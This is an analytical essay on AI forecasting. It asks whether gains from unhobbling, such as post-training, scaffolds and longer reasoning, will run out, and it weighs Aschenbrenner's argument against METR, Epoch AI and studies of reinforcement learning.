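# Whether unhobbling is a one-time stock of gains or a recurring source of AI progress

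## Unhobbling and the two views of its future

In AI forecasting, unhobbling is an improvement, made outside a model's basic training, that lets the model use ability it already has. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, introduced the word in June 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He asked readers to imagine answering a hard math problem with the first thing that came to mind. Most people would fail, but they would do much better with a scratchpad. Language models mostly worked without a scratchpad until about 2022, when researchers found that prompting them to work step by step raised their scores without changing the models.

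Forecasters disagree about how much unhobbling is left to do. Some think there are few such handicaps and that developers will soon have dealt with them all. Others think each advance exposes a new one. The disagreement matters for any forecast that extends a past trend, since part of that trend may have come from gains that developers can't repeat.

### From raw text to a working agent

In pretraining, a developer trains a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and code. The network predicts each next token, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. The resulting network is called the base model. Pretraining loss, also reported as log-perplexity, measures how badly the network predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

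Base models are awkward to use. If a user asks one a question, it may respond with three more, because questions on the internet often come in lists. Predicting text well requires knowledge of grammar and facts and a fair amount of reasoning, so base models have these abilities in some form, but pretraining doesn't direct them at a user's problem.

Post-training, which covers all training after pretraining, does that. OpenAI set the pattern in 2022 with InstructGPT. People wrote about 13,000 example answers for the network to imitate. Others then compared pairs of the network's answers, a second network learned to predict which answer they would prefer, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) pushed the first network towards answers that the second scored highly. The steps after imitation are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Davidson, Denain and colleagues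 (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimate that the whole procedure used about 0.3% as much compute as pretraining.

Reasoning training, a newer kind of post-training, uses reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and programs that must pass a test, to teach a model to think at length before it answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

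A model's performance depends on its inference compute and scaffold as well as its training. Inference compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, mostly to generate thinking tokens, and a user can often get a better answer by paying for more of it. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, notes and a loop in which to act. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, built a simple scaffold that described the situation to the model and then repeatedly asked it to choose a next step, either a piece of reasoning or a command for the computer to run. A model running in such a loop is called an agent.

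*Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, describes post-training as drawing out what a base model already contains. This produces fast gains in addition to the slower gains from improving base models. The essay quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saying that most of the improvement in versions 3.6 and 3.7 of the company's Claude models came from post-training. If that is typical, much of what users experienced as progress in that period was unhobbling or something close to it.

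### Effective compute, time horizon and the ECI

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a laboratory finds a way to reach the same performance with a tenth of the computation, its effective compute grows tenfold, or by one order of magnitude (OOM), without new machines. Aschenbrenner estimated that physical compute and better algorithms were each adding about half an OOM a year, and that together they had added 4.5 to 6 OOMs between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He listed unhobbling as a third source of progress, not included in that total, and called it the hardest of the three to quantify.

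Time horizon measures what a finished system can do. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, run an AI agent on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. In its usual form the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a skilled human takes, b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. At t = h the chance is exactly one half. The horizon is a measure of difficulty and says nothing about how long the agent itself works. Nor does it mean a coin flip on every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the case of GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes: on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed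 at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's 2025 paper found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Newsroom America puts the doubling time on METR's plot at four months. By May 2026 the tasks were too easy to measure the best models well, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks.

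Time horizons vary greatly with the kind of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that task difficulty for an AI hardly changes as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of an apparent burst of progress may come from how horizons are measured.

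The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that the research institute Epoch AI builds from many tests. Individual benchmarks wear out as models approach full marks, so Epoch AI's *Overview* explains how the index links 41 of them, using models that took more than one to work out which are harder. The underlying paper is *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners must compare students who sat different papers. In the form set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*,

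expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is a slope that Epoch AI estimates for each benchmark. A model scores 50% where its capability equals the difficulty. The units are a convention: Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places everything else relative to those two.

The ECI uses only benchmark scores, and a time horizon uses only successes, failures and human completion times, so neither measure can distinguish a better base model from unhobbling. A steady trend in either could come from steady base-model progress, from unhobblings that happened to come at regular intervals, or from a mixture of the two.

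### What Aschenbrenner counted

Aschenbrenner defined unhobbling as fixing obvious ways in which models are "hobbled by default", which unlocks latent abilities and gives models tools. His first example is RLHF. Human raters liked the answers of a small InstructGPT model trained with RLHF as much as those of a model more than 100 times larger without it. Chain of thought, which prompts a model to work step by step, improved performance on mathematics and reasoning problems more than a tenfold increase in effective compute would have.

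A scaffold can arrange several calls to a model so that one makes a plan, others propose solutions and another criticises them. GPT-3.5 with a simple scaffold beat GPT-4 without one on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. On SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, GPT-4 solved about 2% by itself and 14 to 23% inside an agent named Devin. His list also included tools, such as a web browser and a code interpreter, and context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Context length had grown from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to over a million in Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a dictionary and grammar materials placed in its context.

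Some of these examples fit the definition better than others. Prompting a model to show its working doesn't change the model, so any gain must come from abilities it already had. A browser supplies facts the model never had. A longer context usually requires changing the model itself, and reasoning training, which came after the essay, may teach new skills as well as unlock existing ones.

Compute gives a rough test for the doubtful cases. If a fix takes a tiny fraction of the pretraining compute and the gain is large, most of the ability was probably there already. The test only works in hindsight, because nobody can show that an ability was latent until somebody has drawn it out. A claim that today's models are still badly hobbled is therefore always partly a prediction.

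### The first measurements

For agents, Aschenbrenner cited METR's finding that the GPT-4 base model succeeded on 5% of its tasks. He reported that success rose to 20% for the version OpenAI built from that model and released, and to nearly 40% when the same base model was given better post-training, tools and scaffolds.

METR's March 2024 report traces the sources of that climb using 195 tasks, including repairing a broken server, building a simple website and making rough numerical estimates. In a basic scaffold, the base model succeeded 5% of the time (±2 points) and OpenAI's June 2023 version 30% (±6). Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold produced a gain of about the same size. METR's staff then put considerable effort into better tools and prompts, and into a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at each step. Success rose to 38% (±6), but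 the 8-point increase was not statistically significant.

So OpenAI's post-training produced most of the gain, and the data are compatible with the elaborate scaffold having contributed nothing. METR tentatively concluded that outsiders cannot easily make a dramatic difference to a model already competently trained as an agent, although it still expected substantial room for improvement. The early jump is also somewhat inflated, because the staff spent only a day or two getting the base model to work properly, and they had chosen tasks of roughly the right difficulty for the agents of the day, which exaggerates the differences between those agents.

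The other early measurement covered many more techniques. To compare improvements that help with different things, Davidson and colleagues used the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with a technique, and a model without it would need an estimated compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C. For example, chain of thought raised the score of Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM on a test of school mathematics by more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. The larger model took about nine times the compute to train, so the gain is about nine.

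| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| An agent that searches over possible actions | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 times |
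| A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science; over 67 on mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques in the survey gave gains equivalent to more than 5 times the compute, and many gave more than 20 times. Aschenbrenner summarised the range as 5 to 30 times effective compute on many benchmarks, or 0.7 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. Physical compute growing at half an order of magnitude a year would take one and a half to three years to add as much.

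I would not lean hard on the individual numbers, and neither do the people who produced them.

 

Davidson and colleagues worked entirely from results in other people's papers, and researchers tend to report the benchmarks where their own methods do best. The ratio also becomes very large where extra training compute barely helps. One of their fitted estimates, for a mathematics benchmark, was 1.2 million, and they called such figures implausible. Chain of thought helped newer models less than it helped PaLM. Most of the gains were narrow, while extra training compute tends to help with nearly everything. Davidson and colleagues also suspected that combining several techniques on the same task yields much less than the product of their separate gains. Their results still support a rough estimate of one or two orders of magnitude on the tasks a technique suits, usually for under 1% of the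 cost of pretraining.

### Two views and one between them

We can write the yearly growth in capability as b + u, where b comes from better base models and u from unhobbling. In the measurements above, u was large in 2022 and 2023. The two views differ on what happens to u after that.

On the one-time view, models have a fixed set of handicaps. Removing each one produces a single gain, so once developers have removed them all, u falls to zero and stays there. Progress then continues at the pace set by b.

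On the recurring view, new handicaps worth removing keep appearing. If a model can only answer short questions, nobody has a reason to notice that it forgets everything overnight. Once it can work for a day, forgetting becomes what limits it, and a fix becomes valuable. On this view, u stays above zero as long as developers keep looking for handicaps to remove, even if base models stop improving.

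On the intermediate view, the supply depends on the base models, so u refills only while b is positive. Some techniques help a weak model little and a strong one a lot, so each new generation makes a few more of them useful, and a halt in base-model progress would eventually halt unhobbling too. Davidson and colleagues reported evidence for this in 2023. Chain of thought usually helped larger models more, and small models struggled to learn to use tools. Their survey also gives some support to the other two views. They classed majority voting over many answers as a probable one-time gain, because there may not be a much better way to choose among the answers, and they pointed to verifiers and agents as techniques that researchers had already improved more than once.

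In November 2026, Tom Davidson, the survey's lead author, returned to the related possibility that much algorithmic progress depends on methods that emerge only at new scales of training (Davidson, 2026, *Updates from METR report*). If so, progress could slow sharply once developers can no longer increase training compute. He leaves the question open, but notes that METR's failure to find any foreseeable bottleneck counts somewhat against that possibility.

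### A higher level or a faster rate

A one-time gain raises the level of capability without changing the later rate of progress, while a recurring source adds to that rate. The two look the same while the gains are still arriving.

In this example, an index starts at 100, and each year base models add 10 points and unhobbling adds 5, so after three years it stands at 145 on every view. The one-time list runs out at that point. The index is measured again three years later in two cases, one where base models keep improving and one where their progress stops. For simplicity, the intermediate view's refills stop as soon as base models stop improving.

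| View | Year 3 | Year 6, base models still improving | Year 6, base models at a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time | 145 | 175 | 145 |
| Intermediate | 145 | 190 | 145 |
| Recurring | 145 | 190 | 160 |

Someone who fits a line through the first three years gets 15 points a year and forecasts 190. If the list has run out, that forecast is 15 points too high, and fitting the line more carefully would not have revealed the error. The predictions of the intermediate and recurring views differ only when base models stall, so a period of rapid scaling gives little evidence for one over the other.

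The same ambiguity arose with real data in November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times). In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and suspected a mixture of a substantial jump when Mythos, a new and larger family of models, arrived and a slope 1.63 times the earlier one afterward. METR had argued against a jump alone, but the mixture fitted the points quite well. Two more years at double speed would bring four years of progress at the old pace, compared with about three and a quarter at 1.63 times the speed. Even a real change of slope would not establish the recurring view, because METR attributed most of the acceleration to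 AI systems doing AI research, which can speed up work on base models as easily as work on removing handicaps.

"Finite" and "soon exhausted" are also different claims. Aschenbrenner thought unhobblings "likely finite" in the same chapter that forecast large gains from them through 2027. A list of 40 handicaps, removed at two a year, lasts two decades, which for most forecasts is effectively unlimited. Conversely, an endless supply of handicaps can yield a limited total gain. If the first fix is worth 5 points and each later one is worth half as much as the one before, the gains add up to 10 points, and a forecaster should treat them as a one-time gain. Forecasters therefore learn little from counting the remaining handicaps unless they have some idea of how much each fix is worth and how fast developers can make it.

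## The argument that the supply of handicaps is finite

Aschenbrenner called unhobblings finite in an addendum to his chapter of *Situational Awareness*, under the heading "It's this decade or bust". He expects AGI (artificial general intelligence, in his usage a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher) either within about ten years or much later. Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI takes, so he spreads his uncertainty over orders of magnitude instead of years. He estimates that developers would add about 5 orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4 and more than 10 over the decade. He expects "a slow slog" after the early 2030s, because so much of the growth comes from "one-time gains".

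A company can go from spending a million dollars on a model to spending $100 billion on a computing cluster, but it can't repeat that increase in an economy that grows about 2% a year. Chip designers can move from general-purpose chips to AI-specific ones only once. Aschenbrenner expects algorithmic progress to slow because the money and people going into research can't keep multiplying, but he doubts that it will reach a hard limit. He makes an exception in parentheses for unhobblings, which he calls "likely finite", but gives no reason. His forecast doesn't depend on this exception, since slower growth in research effort would slow progress even if there were infinitely many handicaps left to remove.

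The rest of the chapter is very optimistic about unhobbling. Aschenbrenner says the models of 2024 still had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer, mostly answered without thinking first, and couldn't work on something independently for a week. He expected fixes for all of this by the end of 2027, and with them a "drop-in remote worker" that joins a company, reads its documents and completes projects lasting weeks.

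Limited thinking time was the largest handicap. Models could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens, about as much as a person thinks in a few minutes. Aschenbrenner imagined them using millions of tokens, equivalent to months of thought, which would take 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more inference compute. In the board game Hex, about 1.2 OOMs of extra compute during play can replace 1 OOM of training compute. At a similar ratio, 4 OOMs of extra inference compute would replace roughly 3 OOMs of pretraining compute, which he compared to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

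The two statements are compatible, since a large stock can still run out. Together they imply a sharper slowdown than the addendum describes. Three OOMs over the three and a half years from June 2024 to the end of 2027 is almost 0.9 a year, while Aschenbrenner expected compute and better algorithms together to add about 1 a year. If no handicaps remained after that, annual growth in OOMs would fall by nearly half, even with spending still rising.

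A reader who wants an argument for the remark in brackets has to assemble one from the rest of the chapter. It needs roughly these premises:

1. Unhobbling releases only ability that the base model already has.
2. A base model has a limited amount of such hidden ability.
3. Developers take the largest and cheapest gains first.
4. The standard of comparison is a human worker with a memory, a computer and time to think, so the list of handicaps ends when models have these too.

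If unhobbling only releases ability that a base model already has, and that ability is limited, then unhobbling can improve each base model only so much. Taking the largest gains first gets developers most of the way to that limit early. The argument also defines handicaps by comparison with humans, so the list of handicaps is supposed to run out even if base models keep improving.

### Does reasoning training add ability?

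Read strictly, the first premise is true by definition, since an improvement that adds ability isn't an unhobbling. The open question is how much of what developers do after pretraining fits the definition. Researchers have examined this most closely for reasoning training, usually by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each independent attempt,

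pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that is right 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1%, a pass@100 of 63% and a pass@256 of 92%. If reasoning training only makes existing answers more likely, the base model should catch up with the trained one as k, the number of tries, grows, because it can reach the same answers. The trained model should stay ahead if training adds ability.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this comparison on mathematics, programming and visual problems, and found that base models usually did more than catch up. These are their results for a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics problems that they had kept out of training:

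| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training made the model nearly three times as reliable on a single attempt but reduced the range of problems it could solve at all. Given up to 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 and a trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

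A model given that many attempts might guess a number correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rare successes. The base model produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest solvable problems in a set of school mathematics. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible because a program must pass every test.

Later experiments on other small models mostly support this result. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) repeats it with models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the base model, given 64 attempts at each problem, could already solve all 29 that training had apparently fixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes, "RL sharpens. It does not expand". However, its evidence comes from a single 14-billion-parameter model tested on 30 problems,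 where a gain of 4.8 percentage points is between one and two problems.

These models may have had too little training, so *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) included models with unusually long reinforcement learning and compared them with their starting models question by question. Out of 3,404 questions, one model solved 48 that its starting model never had, but failed on 175 that its starting model had solved. Luck on borderline questions would add to both counts, but it wouldn't explain why the losses were more than three times the gains. Long training still made models much more reliable. On a hard graph-colouring task, a long-trained model was right on its first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for its starting model, though both solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts.

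### Evidence for new ability

A model's pass@256 can fall even when it learns to solve new problems, because it may lose the ability to solve a larger number of others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain why pass@256 tends to fall. Models commonly make eight attempts at each training problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the estimated pass@256 is already 1 − (7/8)^256, which differs from 1 by about one part in 700 trillion. More training on that problem can't meaningfully raise the figure, but it makes the model's answers less varied, so the model loses solutions to other problems. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Even in ordinary training, the model became able to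 solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, though it lost a larger number of others.

The clearest case of a new skill comes from programming puzzles. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) took an old computer game about sorting robots, invented a programming language for it that no model could have seen in pretraining, and wrote new puzzles. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model failed all 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed, since there were no successes to reward. The team therefore rewarded the model first for each test its program passed, then only for complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model almost never succeeded, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

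*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a similar result for models that solve mazes shown as pictures. The base model never solved mazes of five or more steps in 512 attempts, and training extended its useful range from two steps to about six. At eight steps or more, the trained model was again close to failing, so the new ability also had a limit.

The evidence for agents is thinner. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used reinforcement learning to train a model to answer questions with a search tool. On questions where the second search depends on what the first one finds, the number it could solve in 64 attempts rose from 77 to 81 out of 100. It gained five problems and lost one, a split that could easily be chance. Their comparison with imitation is more convincing. A copy of the model trained to imitate expert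 solutions to the same training problems fell to 73. The reinforcement-learning version solved nine problems that this copy couldn't, while the copy solved one that the reinforcement-learning version couldn't.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, tried to reconcile the two sides with a two-stage theory. Early training strengthens answers the model already gives often, which narrows its range. Once those answers are close to certain, rarer and better ones can become more common, so prolonged training can widen the range again. The mechanism is plausible, but the order of the stages doesn't match some of the other data. Wu and colleagues saw coverage on two benchmarks rise partway through training and end below where it started, and Chen and colleagues saw new problems become solvable early on.

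Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new skill. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as building long solutions out of short steps that the model can already do. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. Its chance of solving the problem is about 1 in 70,000, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the chance rises to nearly 8%. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but the model can now solve a problem that it effectively couldn't solve before.

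Some methods used after pretraining do add ability. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from the worked solutions of a stronger model, raised scores at every number of attempts (k). In *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026), supervised training likewise produced a lead over the base model that lasted up to very large k. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) sensibly argues that training can create ability when search, interaction with an environment or new information changes what the model produces, and that otherwise it mostly reweights what is already there.

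The first premise holds for a good deal of reasoning training on small models, but not for post-training as a whole. A forecaster who counts every gain after pretraining as unhobbling therefore can't also assume that the base model limits the total gain. The reasoning experiments mostly used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and this literature includes no such comparison for the largest commercial models.

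### How much hidden ability is there?

Base models have no strict limit of the kind pass@k might suggest. As Wu and colleagues point out, a language model gives every possible text, including every correct solution, some probability, however small. With enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct solution. A useful limit therefore has to depend on which solutions are common enough for training to find with a realistic amount of compute.

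Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how often a rare behavior must succeed during reinforcement learning before a model learns it. They trained tiny language models from scratch on puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but after repeated failures the player should try a hammer. They chose the training games to control how rarely the model tried the hammer at the right moment. The reinforcement learning compared attempts in groups, and a group could teach the switch to the hammer only if at least one attempt switched and won. The model had even odds of learning to switch when about 35 groups over the whole run included such an attempt.

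When the hammer appeared in only 1 of 232 such decisions, no run learned to use it. With four to eight times the training, 15 of 20 runs did. The formula requires about four times the original training for an even chance of success in the 1-in-232 case, and about 40 times for a switch ten times rarer, so the training required rises in proportion to rarity. More training can therefore move the limit, but it is still a limit in practice because the chance of finding a complete solution by luck can shrink exponentially with the solution's length. In that case, each tenfold increase in training would lengthen the solutions the model can find by only a fixed number of steps.

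Better feedback can avoid much of this burden, as the partial rewards in the robot puzzles did. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports more generally that frequent, correct rewards can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows. A few examples can have the same effect. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on strings of digits, rotating the string and changing its first digit, then tested them on problems that required both in sequence. Each model performed the single operations almost perfectly, but none solved a combined problem in 64 attempts. Two of the three still solved none after reinforcement learning. After 100 examples of combined problems, one of those two solved 6% on a first attempt, and reinforcement learning then raised that to 45%.

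The third model went from zero to 48% without examples. Qu traced this to rare successes that the test had missed. Before training, the model could solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning never raised models that had learned only one of the two operations above zero. Qu concludes that whether reinforcement learning creates ability depends on the state of the base model. If the model can already produce complete solutions, training amplifies them. If it has the parts but can't combine them, it may need examples or partial rewards, and if a part is missing, something has to supply it.

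This supports a weaker form of the second premise. A fixed base model has a limited set of facts and basic skills, and rewards alone are a poor way to add to it. But even a small set of skills can combine in an unlimited number of ways, so the limit on what the model could do with them remains unknown. A better base model also brings new facts and skills, so the limits would have to be worked out again.

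### Do the largest gains come first?

Aschenbrenner's estimates are evidence against the third premise. By 2024 developers were using step-by-step prompting, tools and scaffolds, which he valued at roughly 1 OOM each. Long thinking, which he valued at about 3 OOMs, was still to come. That figure was a forecast, and it converted thinking time into training compute at a rate taken from a board game. Still, anyone who uses the chapter to argue that handicaps will soon run out has to explain why the largest one remained after several smaller ones had been removed.

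One reason is that developers can only make the gains available to them at the time. In 2024 a model that tried to think for long would go off course or get stuck, so letting it use more tokens helped little. Aschenbrenner thought that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to catch their own errors and make plans, after which the extra tokens would help a great deal. Prompting came first because it needed no training. Developers probably find gains roughly in order of how easy they are to get, and in order of size only among those that are easy at the same time. Researchers also don't know how large a gain a method will bring until they have tried it.

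Even if the gains did arrive in order of size, progress wouldn't have to slow. Suppose the first fix is worth 1 unit, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, and that developers find one in the first year, two in the second, four in the third and eight in the fourth. The yearly gains are 1, 0.83, 0.76 and 0.73, and they level off at about 0.69 if the number of fixes keeps doubling every year. If developers instead found one fix a year, the gain in the tenth year would be 0.1. Aschenbrenner reasons similarly about algorithms in general, arguing that growing research effort makes up for harder problems until the effort stops growing. On that reasoning, progress depends more on when the boom in AI investment ends than on how many handicaps are left.

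### Why should a human worker be the limit?

Humans are a sensible yardstick for a model's usefulness. Most jobs were designed for people, and the easiest way to notice what a model lacks is to compare it with a colleague who has it. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes on AI, makes the economic case in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and Patel put the revenue of AI laboratories about four orders of magnitude lower. He attributed this to models being much less capable than those workers. As long as such a gap exists, developers have good reason to work through the list of differences between models and people.

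The list of handicaps could continue even after the differences between an AI and a human worker are gone. Patel also notes that hiring is slow and risky because employers can't easily tell who is good, whereas a company could start another copy of an AI worker it had already vetted. Because humans can't be copied, developers can't find out what is holding back a thousand copies working together by comparing an AI with a human worker. The copies might duplicate each other's work or fail to pass on what they learn. Developers would have every reason to fix such problems, which aren't on Aschenbrenner's list.

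Thinking time has no natural stopping point at the human level either. Aschenbrenner equates tokens with human thought at 100 a minute and 40 hours a week, which makes a week 240,000 tokens and a 40-year career a little under half a billion. His table stops at millions of tokens, or several months, but he gives no reason why a model that can think usefully for months couldn't think for the equivalent of several careers. Elsewhere in the chapter, he doesn't treat human ability as a ceiling. He expects superintelligence soon after AGI and draws an analogy to the Go program AlphaGo. It began by imitating human games, then played itself millions of times until it found moves that no human would have made.

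The items on the list also come in degrees. Context length had already grown several hundredfold by mid-2024, and Aschenbrenner still listed long-term memory as missing. Developers may improve memory many times before it matches a good employee's, and each improvement may be worth as much as a separate item, so a list of five items could still yield many gains.

### From finite to soon exhausted

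The argument holds up only for one base model at a time. With a given budget and no new source of information, prompts, scaffolds and rewards can probably improve that model's performance only so far. But none of the four premises shows how much improvement remains or how quickly developers are using it up.

One possible estimate, based on Aschenbrenner's figures, is that developers will use up a stock of 3 OOMs by the end of 2027. If the stock were 6 OOMs and developers used it at the same rate, it would last until the middle of 2031. By then his other one-time gains, in spending and in chips, would also be running out, and it would be very hard to tell from the trend alone which of them had caused the slowdown.

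## Reasoning training and longer thinking as a test case

The largest gain on Aschenbrenner's list, from letting models think for longer, started three months after his essay. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first of what developers now call reasoning models. There are now two years of results, enough to test whether developers can repeat a large unhobbling.

The gain comes from two changes with different costs. Reasoning training makes each token of thinking more useful, and the developer pays for it once, before release. The model can also use many more tokens, which someone pays for on every question. A company can spread the cost of training over billions of answers, but if a model thinks 30 times longer, each answer costs about 30 times as much, however many customers there are.

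### How much came from thinking longer

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Toby Ord built on his earlier attempt to separate the two parts. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. He plotted each model's accuracy against the number of tokens it used, on a logarithmic scale. The reasoning model's results at different thinking budgets lay close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of percentage points to its accuracy.

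Extending that line back to the older model's token count gives an estimate of how well the reasoning model would do with equally short answers. The gap between the two models at that point is the gain from training alone. The rest of the reasoning model's gain comes from longer thinking.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
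| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The reasoning model used up to about 30 times as many tokens. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, who published the data, had attributed about half of the gain to training. They compared the older model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched off. Even then, the newer model wrote out about twice as much reasoning as the older one, so their estimate of the gain from training included some of the gain from longer thinking.

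This comparison covers one pair of models on three benchmarks, and Epoch AI notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet may not be simply the older model with reasoning training added. If Anthropic made other improvements too, reasoning training accounts for even less of the gain at equal length. The shares also can't be read as separate effects, because the older model couldn't have made good use of 30 times the tokens. Most of the 45 points on the last benchmark therefore needed both the training and the tokens. The split is more useful for working out how much of the cost comes from training and how much from use. By Ord's rough figures, the first reasoning models cost about 1% more to train, and getting their best answers cost 30 times as much.

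### Ten times the training for three times the thinking

Developers could then either let models think for even longer or do more reasoning training. Ord estimated the value of each from two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1. Both show accuracy on the AIME, one against the compute used in reasoning training and the other against inference compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but a later version of the charts confirmed that each axis is logarithmic and covers a hundredfold increase.

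A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reasoning training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The training line is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take roughly 10,000 times the compute. If T times the thinking and R times the reasoning training give the same improvement, then

R = T²

Ten times the reasoning training is therefore worth about three times the thinking, since the square root of 10 is 3.2.

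Later models fit this rule. In a chart from the launch of o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model, accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% as reasoning training increases 10,000-fold. With about ten times o1's reasoning training, o3 matches o1's scores using about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 needs about a third of o3's tokens on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, which would fit another tenfold increase, though OpenAI hasn't disclosed one. A better base model probably doesn't explain these savings, because SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model.

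Ord compared this with pretraining, where each jump from one GPT model to the next, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, took about 100 times more compute. Two older studies suggest that matching such a jump by thinking longer would take about 1,000 times more inference compute. Ord squared that figure to estimate that a GPT-sized jump would take a million times more reasoning training.

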